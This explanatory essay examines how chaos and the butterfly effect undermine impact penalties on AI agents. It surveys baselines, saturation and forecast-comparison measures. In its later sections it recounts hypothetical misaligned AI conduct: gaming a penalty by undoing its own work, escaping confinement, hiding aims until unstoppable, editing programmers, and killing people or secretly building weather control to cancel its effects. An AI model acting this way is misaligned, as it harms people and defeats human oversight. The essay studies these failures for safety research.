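# The butterfly effect and penalties on how much an AI changes the world

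## How impact penalties work and what chaos is

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's objective in proportion to how much the agent's actions change the world. An agent here is any program that chooses actions to score well on an objective. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to keep a capable system from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. The butterfly effect is the growth of a tiny disturbance in a chaotic system until the system's later state is completely different. If nearly every act eventually changes nearly everything, a penalty on change may be about the same for a harmless act and a catastrophe. How serious this problem is depends on what the penalty compares and what chaos makes unpredictable.

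### The penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water on the shortest path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalize breaking vases, but the robot could also short out a socket, damage a wall, scratch the furniture or bump into someone, and the list could go on indefinitely. Writing out every such constraint by hand is laborious and brittle, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safe behaviour.

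With a general penalty on change, the designer would not need to write the list. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to think such a penalty might work. First, people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to their liking, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. Second, side effects are similar across jobs. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one penalty might work for both.

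The stakes rise with the agent's power. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that an agent could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet, and the goal "cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient. Their alternative to an ever longer list of prohibitions is the objective

U = u − μR

Here U is the total that the agent tries to maximise. The function u measures success at the task, such as moving the box or filtering the spam. R is the penalty, which grows with the agent's impact on the world, and μ is a scaling factor that sets the penalty's weight relative to task success.

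For example, suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the far side of the room and loses 0.1 for every step. The straight path takes 10 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 12 steps and breaks nothing. Without an impact penalty, the straight path scores 9 points and the detour scores 8.8. If breaking the vase counts as one unit of impact, the detour scores higher when μ is greater than 0.2.

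Suppose the same agent now has a job that requires breaking something, such as making an omelette, an example used in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). If the omelette is worth 10 points and needs three eggs, at one unit of impact each, the agent will make it as long as μ is below about 3.3. Any μ between 0.2 and 3.3 therefore saves the vase and still produces the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint because a flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however many points it was worth.

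If the task score u could rise without limit, a powerful agent might accept an enormous R to get an even larger u. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore cap u at a level the agent can approach without great difficulty, and leave R uncapped. An agent that gets full marks for making a thousand paperclips gains nothing from building a second factory, and is still penalized for the disruption.

R itself is still undefined. To compute it, a designer has to choose a baseline (the world used for comparison), a deviation measure (a rule that turns the difference between two worlds into a number) and a predictive model (the agent's way of predicting the effects of its actions).

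One of the three main baselines is the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began work. Using this baseline penalizes the agent for changes that others make. In a simulated conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues found that it led an agent to take a dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it.

The never-acted baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. For example, an agent might be rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can then score better by putting the vase back on the belt after earning its reward.

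The stepwise-inaction baseline is the world in which the agent did everything it has done so far except its latest action. Using this baseline removes the agent's motive for putting the vase back on the belt. But if the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so designers have to simulate the worlds with and without that action further into the future, with the agent idle in both, to detect the breakage.

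The never-acted and stepwise baselines both need a null action, which counts as doing nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful or hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while holding a heavy box may drop it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, mention a self-driving car entering a bend, where inaction means a crash. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the problem by comparing worlds in which the agent runs with worlds in which it never gets turned on. They imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Both outcomes then have some probability, so one can ask how the world would look given either.

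The deviation measure raises a different difficulty. The most direct kind, a state-difference measure, grows with the distance between the world state after the action and the baseline state. A world state is a full description of how things are at one moment, at some chosen level of detail, and the measured distance depends heavily on that level. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which changes constantly if the description records the position of each blade but stays constant if it records only "the fan is on".

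The agent needs a predictive model because it has to choose before the consequences arrive, so it can only estimate R. The model might predict a single course of events, or it might predict a distribution, meaning the probabilities the agent assigns to the various later outcomes. Amodei and colleagues left both possibilities open when they first described the comparison. The two are nearly the same in a room with a vase, since a robot that walks into a vase can be almost certain of the result, but they differ in a chaotic system.

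### Chaos

In the popular example, a butterfly flaps its wings in Argentina, and three weeks later a tornado strikes Texas that would never have formed in an otherwise identical world without the butterfly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) identifies the mathematical property behind this example as sensitive dependence on initial conditions. A system has the weak form of this property if there is some fixed distance ε such that, arbitrarily close to any starting state, there are other starting states whose paths later end up more than ε away from its path. The weak form does not specify how quickly the paths separate or how many of the nearby starting states behave this way.

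Chaos in the usual sense involves something stronger. Almost all neighbouring starts separate, and on average they do so exponentially:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

In this formula, δ₀ is the initial gap between two states, δ(t) is the gap after time t, and e is the constant 2.718…. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. Gaps grow when λ is positive and shrink when it is negative. The University of Mississippi's *Lyapunov Exponents* gives 1/λ as the natural unit of time, the time in which a gap grows by a factor of e. A gap doubles in a time of (ln 2)/λ.

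Solving the formula for time shows that a gap of δ₀ reaches size Δ after a time of (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). Better measurement therefore helps little. Halving the initial error lengthens the forecast by only one doubling time, and measuring a thousand times more precisely lengthens it by about ten. Greater intelligence does not remove this limit. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, in which no player, human or artificial, can plan where the ball will come back after more than a few bounces.

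A chaotic system is not random, because the same exact state always leads to the same history. Prediction fails only because nobody knows the exact state. Chaos also requires more than exponential separation. Under the rule "multiply by 1.1", any two numbers move apart exponentially, but they just keep moving towards infinity. Chaotic systems typically stretch small gaps and also fold the paths back into a limited region, so that neighbours separate and mix. Because the region is limited, the exponential formula holds only while the gap is small. The growth has to stop once two paths are about as far apart as the region allows.

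The logistic map shows all of this with school arithmetic. May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, drew wide attention to rules of this kind, which are simple and deterministic and can still produce fluctuations that look random. The version that matters here is

x → 4x(1−x)

The rule takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 4x(1 − x), which becomes the next x. The number can represent an animal population as a share of some maximum. A small population grows and a crowded one crashes. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09, and never falls into a repeating cycle.

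At each step the map multiplies a small gap by |4 − 8x|. That factor is 4 at either end of the interval and 0 in the middle, so a gap can shrink on one step and nearly quadruple on the next. Over a long run, the gap doubles per step on average. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, proves that λ equals ln 2 for all but a countable set of starting points. Substituting sin²θ for x shows where the doubling comes from. The expression 4x(1−x) becomes 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it.

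If two copies of the sequence start 10⁻⁷ apart, the typical gap after 10 steps is about 0.0001, too small to see on a graph. After 20 steps it is about 0.1. After 23 steps the formula gives 2²³ × 10⁻⁷, or 0.84, which is most of the interval, and from then on knowing one sequence doesn't help in guessing the other. Knill does the same calculation for an initial error of 10⁻¹⁶, a billion times smaller, and the error still reaches full size by about step 53.

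Yet something about these sequences is very predictable. The University of Victoria's *Ergodic Theory* plots the runs from 0.8 and 0.80000001, which have parted completely after about 24 steps. It then takes the run from 0.3, follows it for 100,000 steps, and records what share of the time it spends in each of a hundred equal slices of the interval. The resulting histogram is fairly smooth, high at both ends and low in the middle, and almost every other starting point gives the same one in the long run. The curve that these histograms approach has an exact formula:

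p(x) = 1/(π√(x(1−x)))

By this formula, a typical run spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1, another 20 per cent above 0.9, and only about 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. Mathematicians call such a curve an invariant distribution because if x is drawn at random from it, applying the map to x gives a result with the same distribution. The angles explain this too, since if θ is equally likely to point in any direction, so is 2θ. "Almost every" allows for exceptions, such as a run that starts at exactly 0.75 and stays there for ever, but a start picked at random has no chance of landing on such a point.

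Many runs viewed at a single moment give the same curve as one run over a long time. A short program by Thiffeault, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, spreads 20,000 starting points evenly over the interval and applies the map 50 times to each. The resulting points are distributed according to p(x). This is closer to a forecaster's position than following one long run. Someone who knows the starting value only to within 10⁻⁷ can predict x quite accurately after five steps. After fifty, the best available forecast is p(x), and it would be the same for a slightly different start.

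Forecasters routinely use this method when a system is too sensitive for an exact prediction. They run a simulation from many randomly chosen starts and average the outcomes. *Ulam Meets Turing* (Rojas and Yampolsky, 2025) explains statements such as "a 40% chance of rain tomorrow" this way, but also proves that the method can fail. For certain values in place of the 4 in the logistic map, almost every start still shares a single long-run distribution, but no computer program can approximate it. Rojas and Yampolsky construct these values so that computing the distribution would solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. Such values are rare in the logistic family, though Rojas and Yampolsky see reasons to expect that similar cases could be common in systems with more variables. Other systems have several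 long-run distributions, each with its own set of starting points. In those systems, a small push across the boundary between two sets changes the long-run distribution as well as the path.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) observe in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that many real environments are chaotic. When an agent in such an environment chooses between acting and taking the null action, it is in effect choosing between two very close starting points. In the logistic map, changing the starting value of x by 10⁻⁷ changes x by about as much as possible by step 23, but does not change the long-run histogram. The dispute over impact penalties is about which of these two facts should count when measuring the agent's impact.

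## The objection that every action has maximal impact

Suppose an agent runs on an ordinary computer and only answers a question. The computer gives off heat, which changes the positions and speeds of the air molecules around it. In a chaotic atmosphere, those changes grow until the weather is completely different from what it would have been. Weather affects when people leave home, how fast they drive and whether they stop to shelter from the rain, so they arrive at different times and sometimes meet different people. Some then have children with different partners. Couples who would have met anyway also have different children, because a delay of seconds at conception can change which genes the child inherits. Naiff and Goel describe the same sequence starting with someone lifting a finger, and note that moral philosophy has to deal with it too.

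The agent can also affect people's timing without changing the weather. Somebody may wait an extra minute for a program to finish, or the agent's job may be to direct traffic through a city. So even someone who doubts that waste heat can change the weather has reason to think that many useful agents will change who is born.

So if R measures how different the world becomes, every action except the null action gets about the same, maximal penalty. This is called saturation. Armstrong and Levinstein, who favour impact penalties, call it the "fundamental challenge" for their approach. They consider part of the problem harmless, since nobody cares if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been. But chaos also produces differences that people care about.

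### How different penalties saturate

The simplest penalty counts how many things an action affects. Even without chaos, every action would incur the maximal penalty, because it affects everything that a light signal from it could reach. Twitching a thumb, for example, moves atoms, and their gravity pulls very slightly on atoms at the other side of the galaxy once the change has had time to travel there. A transistor switching inside the agent's own computer also has this effect, so the agent would incur the maximal penalty just by working out what to do.

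Adding up how far each atom moves, instead of counting the atoms that move at all, would fix the measure only if small disturbances stayed small. The thumb's pull on a distant atom adds almost nothing to the total at first, but in a chaotic world the disturbance grows. In the logistic map, changing the starting value by 0.1 has its full effect within a few steps, while changing it by 10⁻⁷ takes about 23 steps. After that, the average gap between the disturbed and undisturbed sequences is 4/π², or about 0.41, in both cases. This is the average distance between two points drawn independently from the map's long-run distribution.

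Because the nudge takes longer to have a large effect, a designer could try measuring the difference early. After five steps, the nudge has typically grown to only a few millionths. But an early comparison misses delayed harm, as with the vase on the conveyor belt. An ice age takes far longer to develop than a butterfly's tornado, so a comparison within three weeks would miss most of it, and a much later one would find different weather after any action.

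A coarser description of the world can leave out changes to atoms, but not all the larger changes that result from them. Naiff and Goel therefore treat these as separate problems. A description that leaves out molecules may still include the weather on a given day or the names of the people alive, both of which change. Lindner and colleagues agree that coarser features leave the underlying dynamics as sensitive as before.

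Other penalties depend on whether the agent can return the world to a baseline state. The unreachability penalty, which Krakovna and colleagues tested, is 0 if the world is already in that state and 1 if the agent can never get it there. Outside a toy environment the agent never can, so the penalty is always 1. Daniel Filan, interviewing Victoria Krakovna for his AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), pointed out that returning to exactly an earlier state would mean putting every air molecule back in its old position. The starting state is lost even if the agent does nothing, because the air keeps moving.

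Researchers call this the "chaotic world" problem, and distinguish it from the problem of "butterfly effects", which are large consequences that are hard to predict. A remedy for one may not help with the other. A penalty that ignored unpredictable consequences would deal with butterfly effects, but the agent still couldn't restore an earlier state exactly. If the penalty instead measured which options remain open, exact restoration would no longer matter. For example, breaking a vase makes it harder to have a vase in the room, wherever the air molecules are. But the designer would still have to decide which unpredictable consequences the agent should be penalized for. Krakovna told AXRP that there was no good definition of which effects are butterfly effects, and that she was not sure what the right answer was.

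### Why changing the weight does not help

Suppose an agent has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or bring on an ice age. The ice age cools the data centre slightly better and disturbs the individual air molecules no more than normal cooling does, because either action eventually rearranges them completely. The task score u is 0 for doing nothing, 0.9 for normal cooling and 1.0 for the ice age. The penalty R is 0 for doing nothing and 1 for both other actions. The agent picks the action with the highest U = u − μR.

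| Action | u | R | U at μ = 0.5 | U at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Cause an ice age | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

At μ = 0.5 the agent causes the ice age, and at μ = 2 it does nothing. No value of μ makes it cool the building normally, because normal cooling scores higher than the ice age only if 0.9 − μ > 1.0 − μ, which would require 0.9 > 1.0.

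A saturated penalty is the same for every action except doing nothing. It can stop the agent from acting at all, but if the agent does act, it chooses what it would have chosen with no penalty. Replacing μR with μR² or any other function of R makes no difference, since equal values of R still give equal penalties. A hard limit on R fails in the same way, because any limit below 1 rules out normal cooling and any limit of 1 or more permits the ice age.

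This can happen even when the two penalties differ. Let r be the value of R for normal cooling, and keep R at 1 for the ice age. Normal cooling beats doing nothing when μr < 0.9, and it beats the ice age when μ(1 − r) > 0.1. Some μ satisfies both conditions only if r is below 0.9. If r is 0.95, the measure ranks the two actions correctly, but no μ makes normal cooling the best choice. In general, a suitable weight exists only if the ratio of the gentle action's penalty to the drastic action's penalty is smaller than the same ratio for their task scores.

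Armstrong and Levinstein's cap on u would help a little here. If normal cooling already earned the maximum u, the agent would gain nothing by causing an ice age. But the penalty would be the same for both, so the agent would be indifferent between them.

The baseline affects how the penalty applies. With the never-acted baseline, the world diverges permanently after the agent's first action, so stopping cannot reduce R and the agent has no reason to be careful from then on. With the stepwise-inaction baseline, each action adds another penalty, which favours plans with few steps. If normal cooling took a hundred small adjustments and the ice age took a single command, normal cooling would incur the larger penalty.

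Saturation also makes the usual way of choosing μ dangerous. Krakovna told AXRP that the default method is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent starts doing something. She called this ad hoc and said it relies on a broad range of weights at which the agent does its job and still avoids side effects. No such range exists in the data-centre case, because the agent stays idle until μ falls below 1 and then immediately causes the ice age.

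Some designers now let the system adjust the weight while it operates. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does this for attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its own. Its calibration has formal guarantees on how often violations occur. But if normal cooling and an ice age received the same impact score, adjusting the weight could not separate them. That would require a different scoring function, and the calibration method allows functions other than AUP's.

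Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma for chaotic environments in general. Unless the penalty's weight is small, the agent does nothing, but with a small weight it may cause the side effects the penalty was meant to prevent. They add that saturation does the most damage when it affects typical actions, such as moving around, which an agent needs for almost any task. If the environment were highly sensitive only to atypical actions, such as firing a weapon, the agent could still do most tasks under a large penalty on those actions. The chain from waste heat to different children is so troubling because a computer gives off heat whenever it runs.

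Krakovna and colleagues' experiments show what a constant penalty does. In their Box environment, a small grid, an agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the starting state, so the unreachability penalty is 1 for both routes. The researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best result. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe route and 1 is the safe one, the agent scored 0 with the unreachability penalty. It scored close to 1 with relative reachability and attainable utility, two penalties that measure how much the agent has lost access to.

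The sushi restaurant test produced a different kind of failure. The dish on the conveyor belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state always becomes unreachable. The unreachability penalty was therefore 1 for every course of action, including inaction, and had no effect on the agent's choices. The agent passed only because the test checked whether it would take the dish away from the customer, and it had no reason to do that without a working penalty.

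Neither of these grids is chaotic. The penalty was constant because it was all-or-nothing, so the experiments are good evidence of how saturation affects an agent's choices, but not of how often chaos would cause saturation.

### Failure when the world model improves

The agent computes R from its own predictive model, so a change in the model can saturate R even if the world stays the same. Suppose the data-centre agent starts with a simple model that covers the cooling plant, the building and the average temperature outside. In this model, normal cooling affects little beyond the building and an ice age affects everything, so R is 0.1 for normal cooling and 1 for the ice age. At μ = 0.5, normal cooling scores 0.85 and the ice age 0.5. At μ = 2, the scores are 0.7 and −1. The agent cools the building normally at either weight, and its designers conclude that the penalty works.

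The agent then learns more physics, and its model now includes the air outside and the way small disturbances grow. It still cannot predict the weather months ahead, but it can predict that the weather will be different if it acts. If R is the expected distance between the two worlds, this prediction is enough to push R for normal cooling up towards 1. At μ = 0.5, the agent switches to the ice age once R for normal cooling passes 0.8. At μ = 2, it stops working once R passes 0.45. The task, the weight and the definition of impact have not changed.

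Arbital's *Context disaster* describes the general pattern, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and the same decision system causes harm once it is more capable. The article compares testing a weak system to sampling from one barrel to learn about another, when the samples support statistical guarantees only about the first. One of its main examples is an AI that hides its real aims until its programmers can no longer stop it. But saturation requires no deception, and an agent that had honestly minimized its impact all along would fail in the same way.

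Greater capability also gives the agent more options. A weak agent cannot cause an ice age, so at μ = 0.5 it would cool the building normally even if the penalty were already saturated. Its designers could easily credit the penalty for this good behaviour.

Lindner and colleagues expect the tendency towards inaction to be stronger in agents that predict detailed consequences well, for instance with a powerful physics engine. They advise against keeping the agent ignorant, because it has to predict side effects to avoid them. Designers also cannot count on keeping the agent's description of the world coarse, because an advanced system might benefit from revising it to predict better.

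Published tests provide little evidence about how likely this failure is. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), existing impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of its environment. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for predicting what would happen if they did nothing. Those agents had no hidden physics to discover, so the experiments could not have revealed a failure that begins with such a discovery.

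The danger of this failure depends on the weight. In the data-centre case, if μ is above 1, saturation makes the agent idle, which wastes money but harms nobody unless the null action is itself dangerous. A cautious designer could choose such a weight and accept the risk that the agent will one day stop working. But if the data centre suddenly lost its cooling as a result, its operators would have a strong reason to lower μ.

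## Comparing forecasts of large-scale variables

Armstrong and Levinstein's main answer to saturation is for the designer to describe the world only by large-scale variables, and for the agent to compare its forecasts of those variables instead of the values they end up taking. Both steps are needed because a coarse description still includes next month's weather, which almost any act changes, and a forecast that covers every detail will always differ between a world with the agent running and one without it.

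The idea is older than their paper. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2012) started from the premise that a superintelligent AI's goals are the most important fact about it. If it will fill the universe with paperclips, it hardly matters who the next US president is. Conversely, if an AI has low impact, a world without it should look much like the world with it. In *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, Barnett (2019) found that very little published work built on Armstrong's suggestions in the next five years, and that the best-known later measures took a different approach.

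### From worlds to variables

Armstrong and Levinstein write X for the event that the agent turns on and ¬X ("not X") for the event that it stays off. The agent can then estimate the probability of a world w given X, written P(w|X), and its probability given ¬X.

Comparing these probabilities for complete worlds is useless because the two forecasts never overlap, however little the agent does. Every complete world either contains the running agent or does not, so its probability is zero under X or under ¬X.

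Coarse-graining solves this by treating worlds as the same when they agree on a long list of variables. Armstrong's 2012 post called the method "Twenty (million) questions". His suggestions included the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage in every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. By 2015 the twenty million had become twenty billion, and the examples included the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For any world w, V_w is the list of values that all these variables take in w. The penalty is

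R = max_w |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

To compute it, the agent finds how much the probability of each possible list of values differs between the agent being on and being off, and keeps the largest difference.

This works even if nobody cares about circus tickets. The designer includes the variables because an agent would find it hard to gain much power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure them, since the agent only estimates their probabilities. But the designer has to leave out any variable tied too closely to whether the agent is on. The agent's own electricity use would reveal this immediately, while its effect on a whole country's electricity use might be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

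The formula treats two lists as different even if they disagree on only one entry. Armstrong defended this in the comments below his post. He argued that if every variable looks normal except the amount of metal in the upper atmosphere, that exception may be a sign that the AI is misbehaving, and averaging it with the others would hide it.

However, taking the maximum over single lists can make R tiny even for a huge change, if many of the variables are unpredictable. Suppose one variable records whether there is an ice age, and ten others record chaotic yes-or-no events with even odds, such as whether it rains in Dhaka on a certain day. The ten have 1,024 equally likely combinations. If the agent causes an ice age and leaves the other odds alone, the two forecasts have no list in common, but each list has a probability of only 1/1,024, so R is about 0.001. With billions of unpredictable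 variables, R would be practically zero for the same ice age.

Adding up the differences avoids this problem. In this example, half the sum of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)| over all possible lists is 1, however many chaotic variables the designer includes. This measure is 0 when the two forecasts are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. Armstrong's 2012 version used a sum, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of their maximum could also work.

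In the data-centre case, the summed difference might be 0.01 for normal cooling and 1 for the ice age. Normal cooling would then get the highest score at any weight μ between about 0.1 and 90. If the agent later learned that its waste heat changes the weather, that range would stay the same as long as the agent could not predict how.

### Forecasts and outcomes

This depends on the order of the calculation. Armstrong's 2012 post specifies that the agent should estimate the probability with the agent on, then the probability with it off, and then take the difference. If the agent instead estimated directly how different the two worlds would be, chaos would again make the estimate large. The agent might expect its action to move a hurricane, and it would know that the difference was large even if it had no idea where the hurricane would go.

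Suppose a hurricane is certain to hit one of ten sites, each with probability 0.1. An ordinary act, such as running a computer, changes the weather so much that the site hit is independent of the site that would have been hit without the act. The forecast is 0.1 for every site with or without the act, so the difference between the forecasts is 0, even though the act changes which site is hit with probability 0.9. If an agent could steer the hurricane to one particular site, the forecast would change to 1 for that site and 0 for the others.

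| Act | Difference between forecasts | Probability that the site changes |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Reshuffle the weather | 0 | 0.9 |
| Aim the hurricane | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The right-hand column is saturated, so it has the same value for an accidental effect of chaos and an attack, while the middle column has different values for them. Similarly, a tiny nudge to the logistic map completely changes the sequence of values but not their long-run histogram.

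Naiff and Goel restate the twenty-billion-questions measure for a simpler mathematical setting, and their version is on the wrong side of this line. They write Φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s. Their example of a penalty is the expected max-norm,

D = E[‖Φ(s_t) − Φ_t^b‖_∞]

s_t is the state at time t, and Φ_t^b is the list of feature values in the baseline, which may be random. The double bars with the ∞ sign give the largest difference in any one feature, and E is the average over everything the agent is unsure of. If feature i is 1 when the hurricane hits site i and 0 otherwise, the largest difference is 1 whenever the site changes, so D is 0.9 for both reshuffling and aiming. If the agent drew the baseline weather independently, even doing nothing would score 0.9.

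Naiff and Goel say that a measure should count only predictable impact, but their example does not do this. Their general definition leaves the choice of comparison open, so the problem is easy to fix. Averaging each feature first and then taking the largest difference gives 0 for reshuffling and 0.9 for aiming. But an act with even chances of warming or cooling the planet by ten degrees would leave the expected temperature unchanged. Comparing the whole distributions would detect its effect.

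Arbital's *Low impact* also defines the penalty as an expected distance between outcomes. It then objects that if every action rearranges the atmosphere anyway, the agent might as well cause a hurricane where it wants one. This is a good objection to that formula, but comparing forecasts avoids the problem, as the table shows.

Arbital is also wary of limiting the penalty to foreseeable effects, since such a rule might permit an agent to release poison into the environment as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Whether the rule would permit this depends on which variables are forecast. If one of them is the total number of deaths in a region, the agent does not need to know who will die for the deaths to count. Suppose a region has about 10,000 deaths in a normal year, give or take 100. A poison that kills another 1,000 people changes the forecast enough to make the summed difference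 almost 1. If it kills only ten, the summed difference is about 0.04, because ten deaths are few compared with the normal variation. Comparing forecasts can therefore catch a mass poisoning but could easily miss a small one.

The same choice comes up in much simpler worlds. A commenter on the 2012 post proposed testing the idea in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, by penalizing the AI for the number of cells that differ between the runs with and without it. Armstrong replied that this might be too chaotic to be much use. SafeLife, a later set of tests built on a similar grid, compares distributions instead.

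### Why chaos hides the effect of one act

Commenters on Armstrong's 2012 post argued at length about whether comparing forecasts deals with butterfly effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it did not. He argued that even if people sealed the AI in a box, the switching of its transistors would have growing effects on the world outside. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that such effects would be large but would barely change the AI's beliefs about any particular event.

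Christiano suggested thinking of a hurricane as the XOR ("exclusive or") of a million small events, one of which might be a sneeze. The hurricane happens if an odd number of those events happen, and does not happen if the number is even. In this model, changing any single event always changes whether there is a hurricane. But to know whether a sneeze would cause the hurricane or prevent it, the agent would have to know whether an odd or even number of the other events happen.

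Take 1,000 events, and suppose the agent is 99% sure about each of them. For a single event, the gap between the more likely answer and the less likely one is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. Each further independent event multiplies the gap between "odd" and "even" by another 0.98. If the agent now flips one event, it shifts the probability of a hurricane by

0.98^999 ≈ 0.000000002

or about 2 in a billion. If just one of the other events is a fair coin toss, the shift is exactly zero.

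Although real weather is not an XOR, Christiano said the argument only requires that a hurricane be sensitive enough to many different inputs. The agent's uncertainties about those inputs also have to be independent, and there have to be enough of them. If the agent were 99.99% sure about each of the 1,000 events in the XOR, flipping one would shift the forecast by about 82 percentage points. With a million events and the same confidence, a case much more like the atmosphere, the shift would again be far too small to matter.

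A pseudonymous commenter, wedrifid, rejected the argument, saying that the sneeze does prevent the hurricane and that the hurricane's "background probability" exists only in the mind of someone who does not know what will happen. Christiano agreed that the penalty depends on the agent's beliefs, and thought this was why it worked. He added that the world did not have to be random for the penalty to work. Under Yao's XOR lemma, a theorem about computation, if independent yes-or-no questions are each somewhat hard for an agent with limited computing power, the agent can do hardly better than chance at guessing the XOR of many of the answers.

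Christiano's argument is stronger in this part of the exchange. Wedrifid is right that the sneeze makes a difference, but an agent choosing between acts can only use its forecasts. If it expects the same mix of hurricanes and calm days whatever it does, hurricanes give it no reason to prefer one act to another.

The agent's knowledge also matters in two other measures that Armstrong and Levinstein propose. One measures how important it is to know X (whether the agent is on). The designer picks a large set of utility functions (ways of scoring how well the future goes) and a large set of facts about the world. R is the biggest change that learning X makes to the expected score on any of these functions, given any selection of the facts. Chaos can cause saturation under this measure too. In the hurricane model, if the selected facts determined the outcomes of the other 999 events, learning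 the outcome of the last one would reveal whether the hurricane happened. The designer would have to keep such detailed facts out of the set.

The other measure is undetectability. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who looks at the world some time after the agent ran, perhaps fifty years, and receives a growing random sample of everything there is to know about it. They measure how large the sample has to be before one answer to the question "was the agent on?" is ten times better supported than the other. An agent that had changed the world greatly would leave traces everywhere, so a tiny sample would be enough. As printed, their R is the size of the sample, so subtracting it would reward an agent for being easy to detect. A designer would have to reverse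 the scale, for instance by using one minus the sampled share. Chaos would then help the agent score well, because it scrambles the traces of small acts.

### Predictable side effects and attempts to cancel them

Yudkowsky's other objection in the 2012 comments concerned what the agent would do to keep its penalty low. He imagined a question-answering AI that tells someone whether a computer program halts. The answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the AI realizes this, it escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

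Christiano's argument implied that the AI could not know what the sneeze would do, so wedrifid offered a version in which it could. Suppose the program halts only if a certain theorem is true, and the theorem leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI can foresee roughly where this will lead. It may also foresee that refusing to answer would change things even more, because the refusal would show how significant the answer was. Yudkowsky praised the example and said his own would have been an answer that made a researcher break up with their partner, after which the AI would go to any lengths to reunite them. He thought one predictable effect of this kind was enough to defeat the scheme.

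These examples do not involve chaos. A penalty on predictable impact should cover the effects of a new energy source, but the agent might respond by using its power to cancel them. Yudkowsky expected an AI with a large penalty on its effects to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back towards the course it would have taken without the AI.

Christiano's reply relies on the cap on u. Suppose u is always between 0 and 1, and doing nothing carries no penalty. The agent can then always get a total of at least 0 by doing nothing, so it will never accept a penalty greater than 1. If answering the question gives u = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.3, the total is 0.6. A nanotechnology project with a penalty of 1 or more gives a total of at most 0, even if the agent also completes its task perfectly. If the answer has a side effect so large that its penalty is 2, the agent will stay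 silent rather than give the answer and then take over the world to repair the damage.

This works only if doing nothing has a penalty of zero. Wedrifid doubted that it would, since the people who built a silent AI would probably then build a different one. A reply in the thread pointed out that the baseline already allowed for this, because in it a random event replaces the AI's output with a blank. People who see a blank will react the same way whatever caused it, provided they have destroyed any record of the AI's reasoning. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. They still worry that news of an AI having done something could by itself affect economic policy and AI development, in which case there might be no safe weight.

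The cancelling project also has to count as a large impact, which is hard to guarantee if its purpose is to return the variables to their expected values. Armstrong proposed penalizing the largest deviation at any moment, so that an agent could not avoid the penalty by seizing control and then restoring the variables. A commenter objected that if the AI is useful at all, the world will look very different in a hundred million years, so the largest deviation would be huge for any useful act. The commenter suggested giving less weight to later deviations, which would still penalize an early seizure of power but would also reduce the penalty for slow harm.

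Arbital describes other ways an agent might cancel its effects or keep the world from changing. After curing cancer, it might kill enough people to keep the global death rate where it was. It might edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. Or, while painting cars, it might secretly build a weather-control system so that its later acts would no longer disturb the weather.

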